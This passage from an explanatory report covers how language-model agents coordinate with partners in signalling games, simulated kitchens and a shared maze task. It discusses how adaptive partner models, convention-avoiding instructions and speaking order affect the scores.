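Permuting the signals lowered self-play scores because the programs could no longer start with a ready-made signaling code. It doubled the score between different models to 51 because they no longer started with conflicting codes. That is still barely above the safe score of 50, and 28% of those games ended below 50. Gemini's programs scored 90.5 with one another, which is consistent with a pair declining to guess in the first round, for half a point, and then getting the other nine right.

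The newer coding agents sometimes wrote explicit models of their partners. In a test-time kitchen, one of Astra's programs signals the recipe by placing markers on counters and keeps a probability for each way its partner might interpret them. When the partner starts a dish, the program multiplies each interpretation's probability by 0.98 if it predicted the ingredient the partner chose and by 0.02 if it predicted the other ingredient. Before each update, the program mixes 15% of its original probabilities into the current ones.

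Suppose two readings are equally likely. After one dish, the reading that fits it has a probability of 98%. If the next dish contradicts that reading, the other reading's probability rises to 83%. Without the mixing, both would return to 50%, so the mixing helps the program adapt faster to a partner that has changed its mind.

Such a program can adapt only to the kinds of signal its author thought of. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own test partners for this kitchen and recorded that one, which signalled by the number of markers, remained incompatible. Chirra and colleagues didn't measure scores without the adaptive code, so it isn't clear how much of the success depends on it.

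### Avoiding conventions altogether

An agent can also do well with strangers by not relying on arbitrary signals. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short instruction telling agents to do this. In Cat & Dog, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's average score with a copy of itself from −0.75 to the safe score of 5. But in the ten-round game with ordinary signals, it lowered Grok's average from 95.8 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50, because both models revealed the lever every round instead of settling on a signal.

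Caution could explain much of the coding agents' success in the grounded kitchens, where pressing a button reveals the recipe, so partners don't need a private code. It is a poor explanation for their success in the test-time kitchens, which have no such button. Programs from separate runs probably did learn to read one another's signals there.

### Partners that can talk

In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), two language models had to find a path through a maze on a six-by-six grid and could discuss it freely. Each had a map that hid about half the squares, and both had to agree on every move. Their score was the share of the distance to the goal that they covered. Nearly all of the 32 models scored lower when paired with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone.

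Even identical models can use different conventions without noticing. In a game between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mistake was not immediately obvious.

Similarity still helped somewhat. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between identical models than between different ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from the same family, but gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1, a stronger model from another company.

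Scores also depended on which model spoke first. Together, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. O3 set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares when it opened, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style and planned only a few moves ahead. Davidson and colleagues found that one opening message from o3 could substantially improve a game that two weaker models then finished, while bringing o3 in later helped less.
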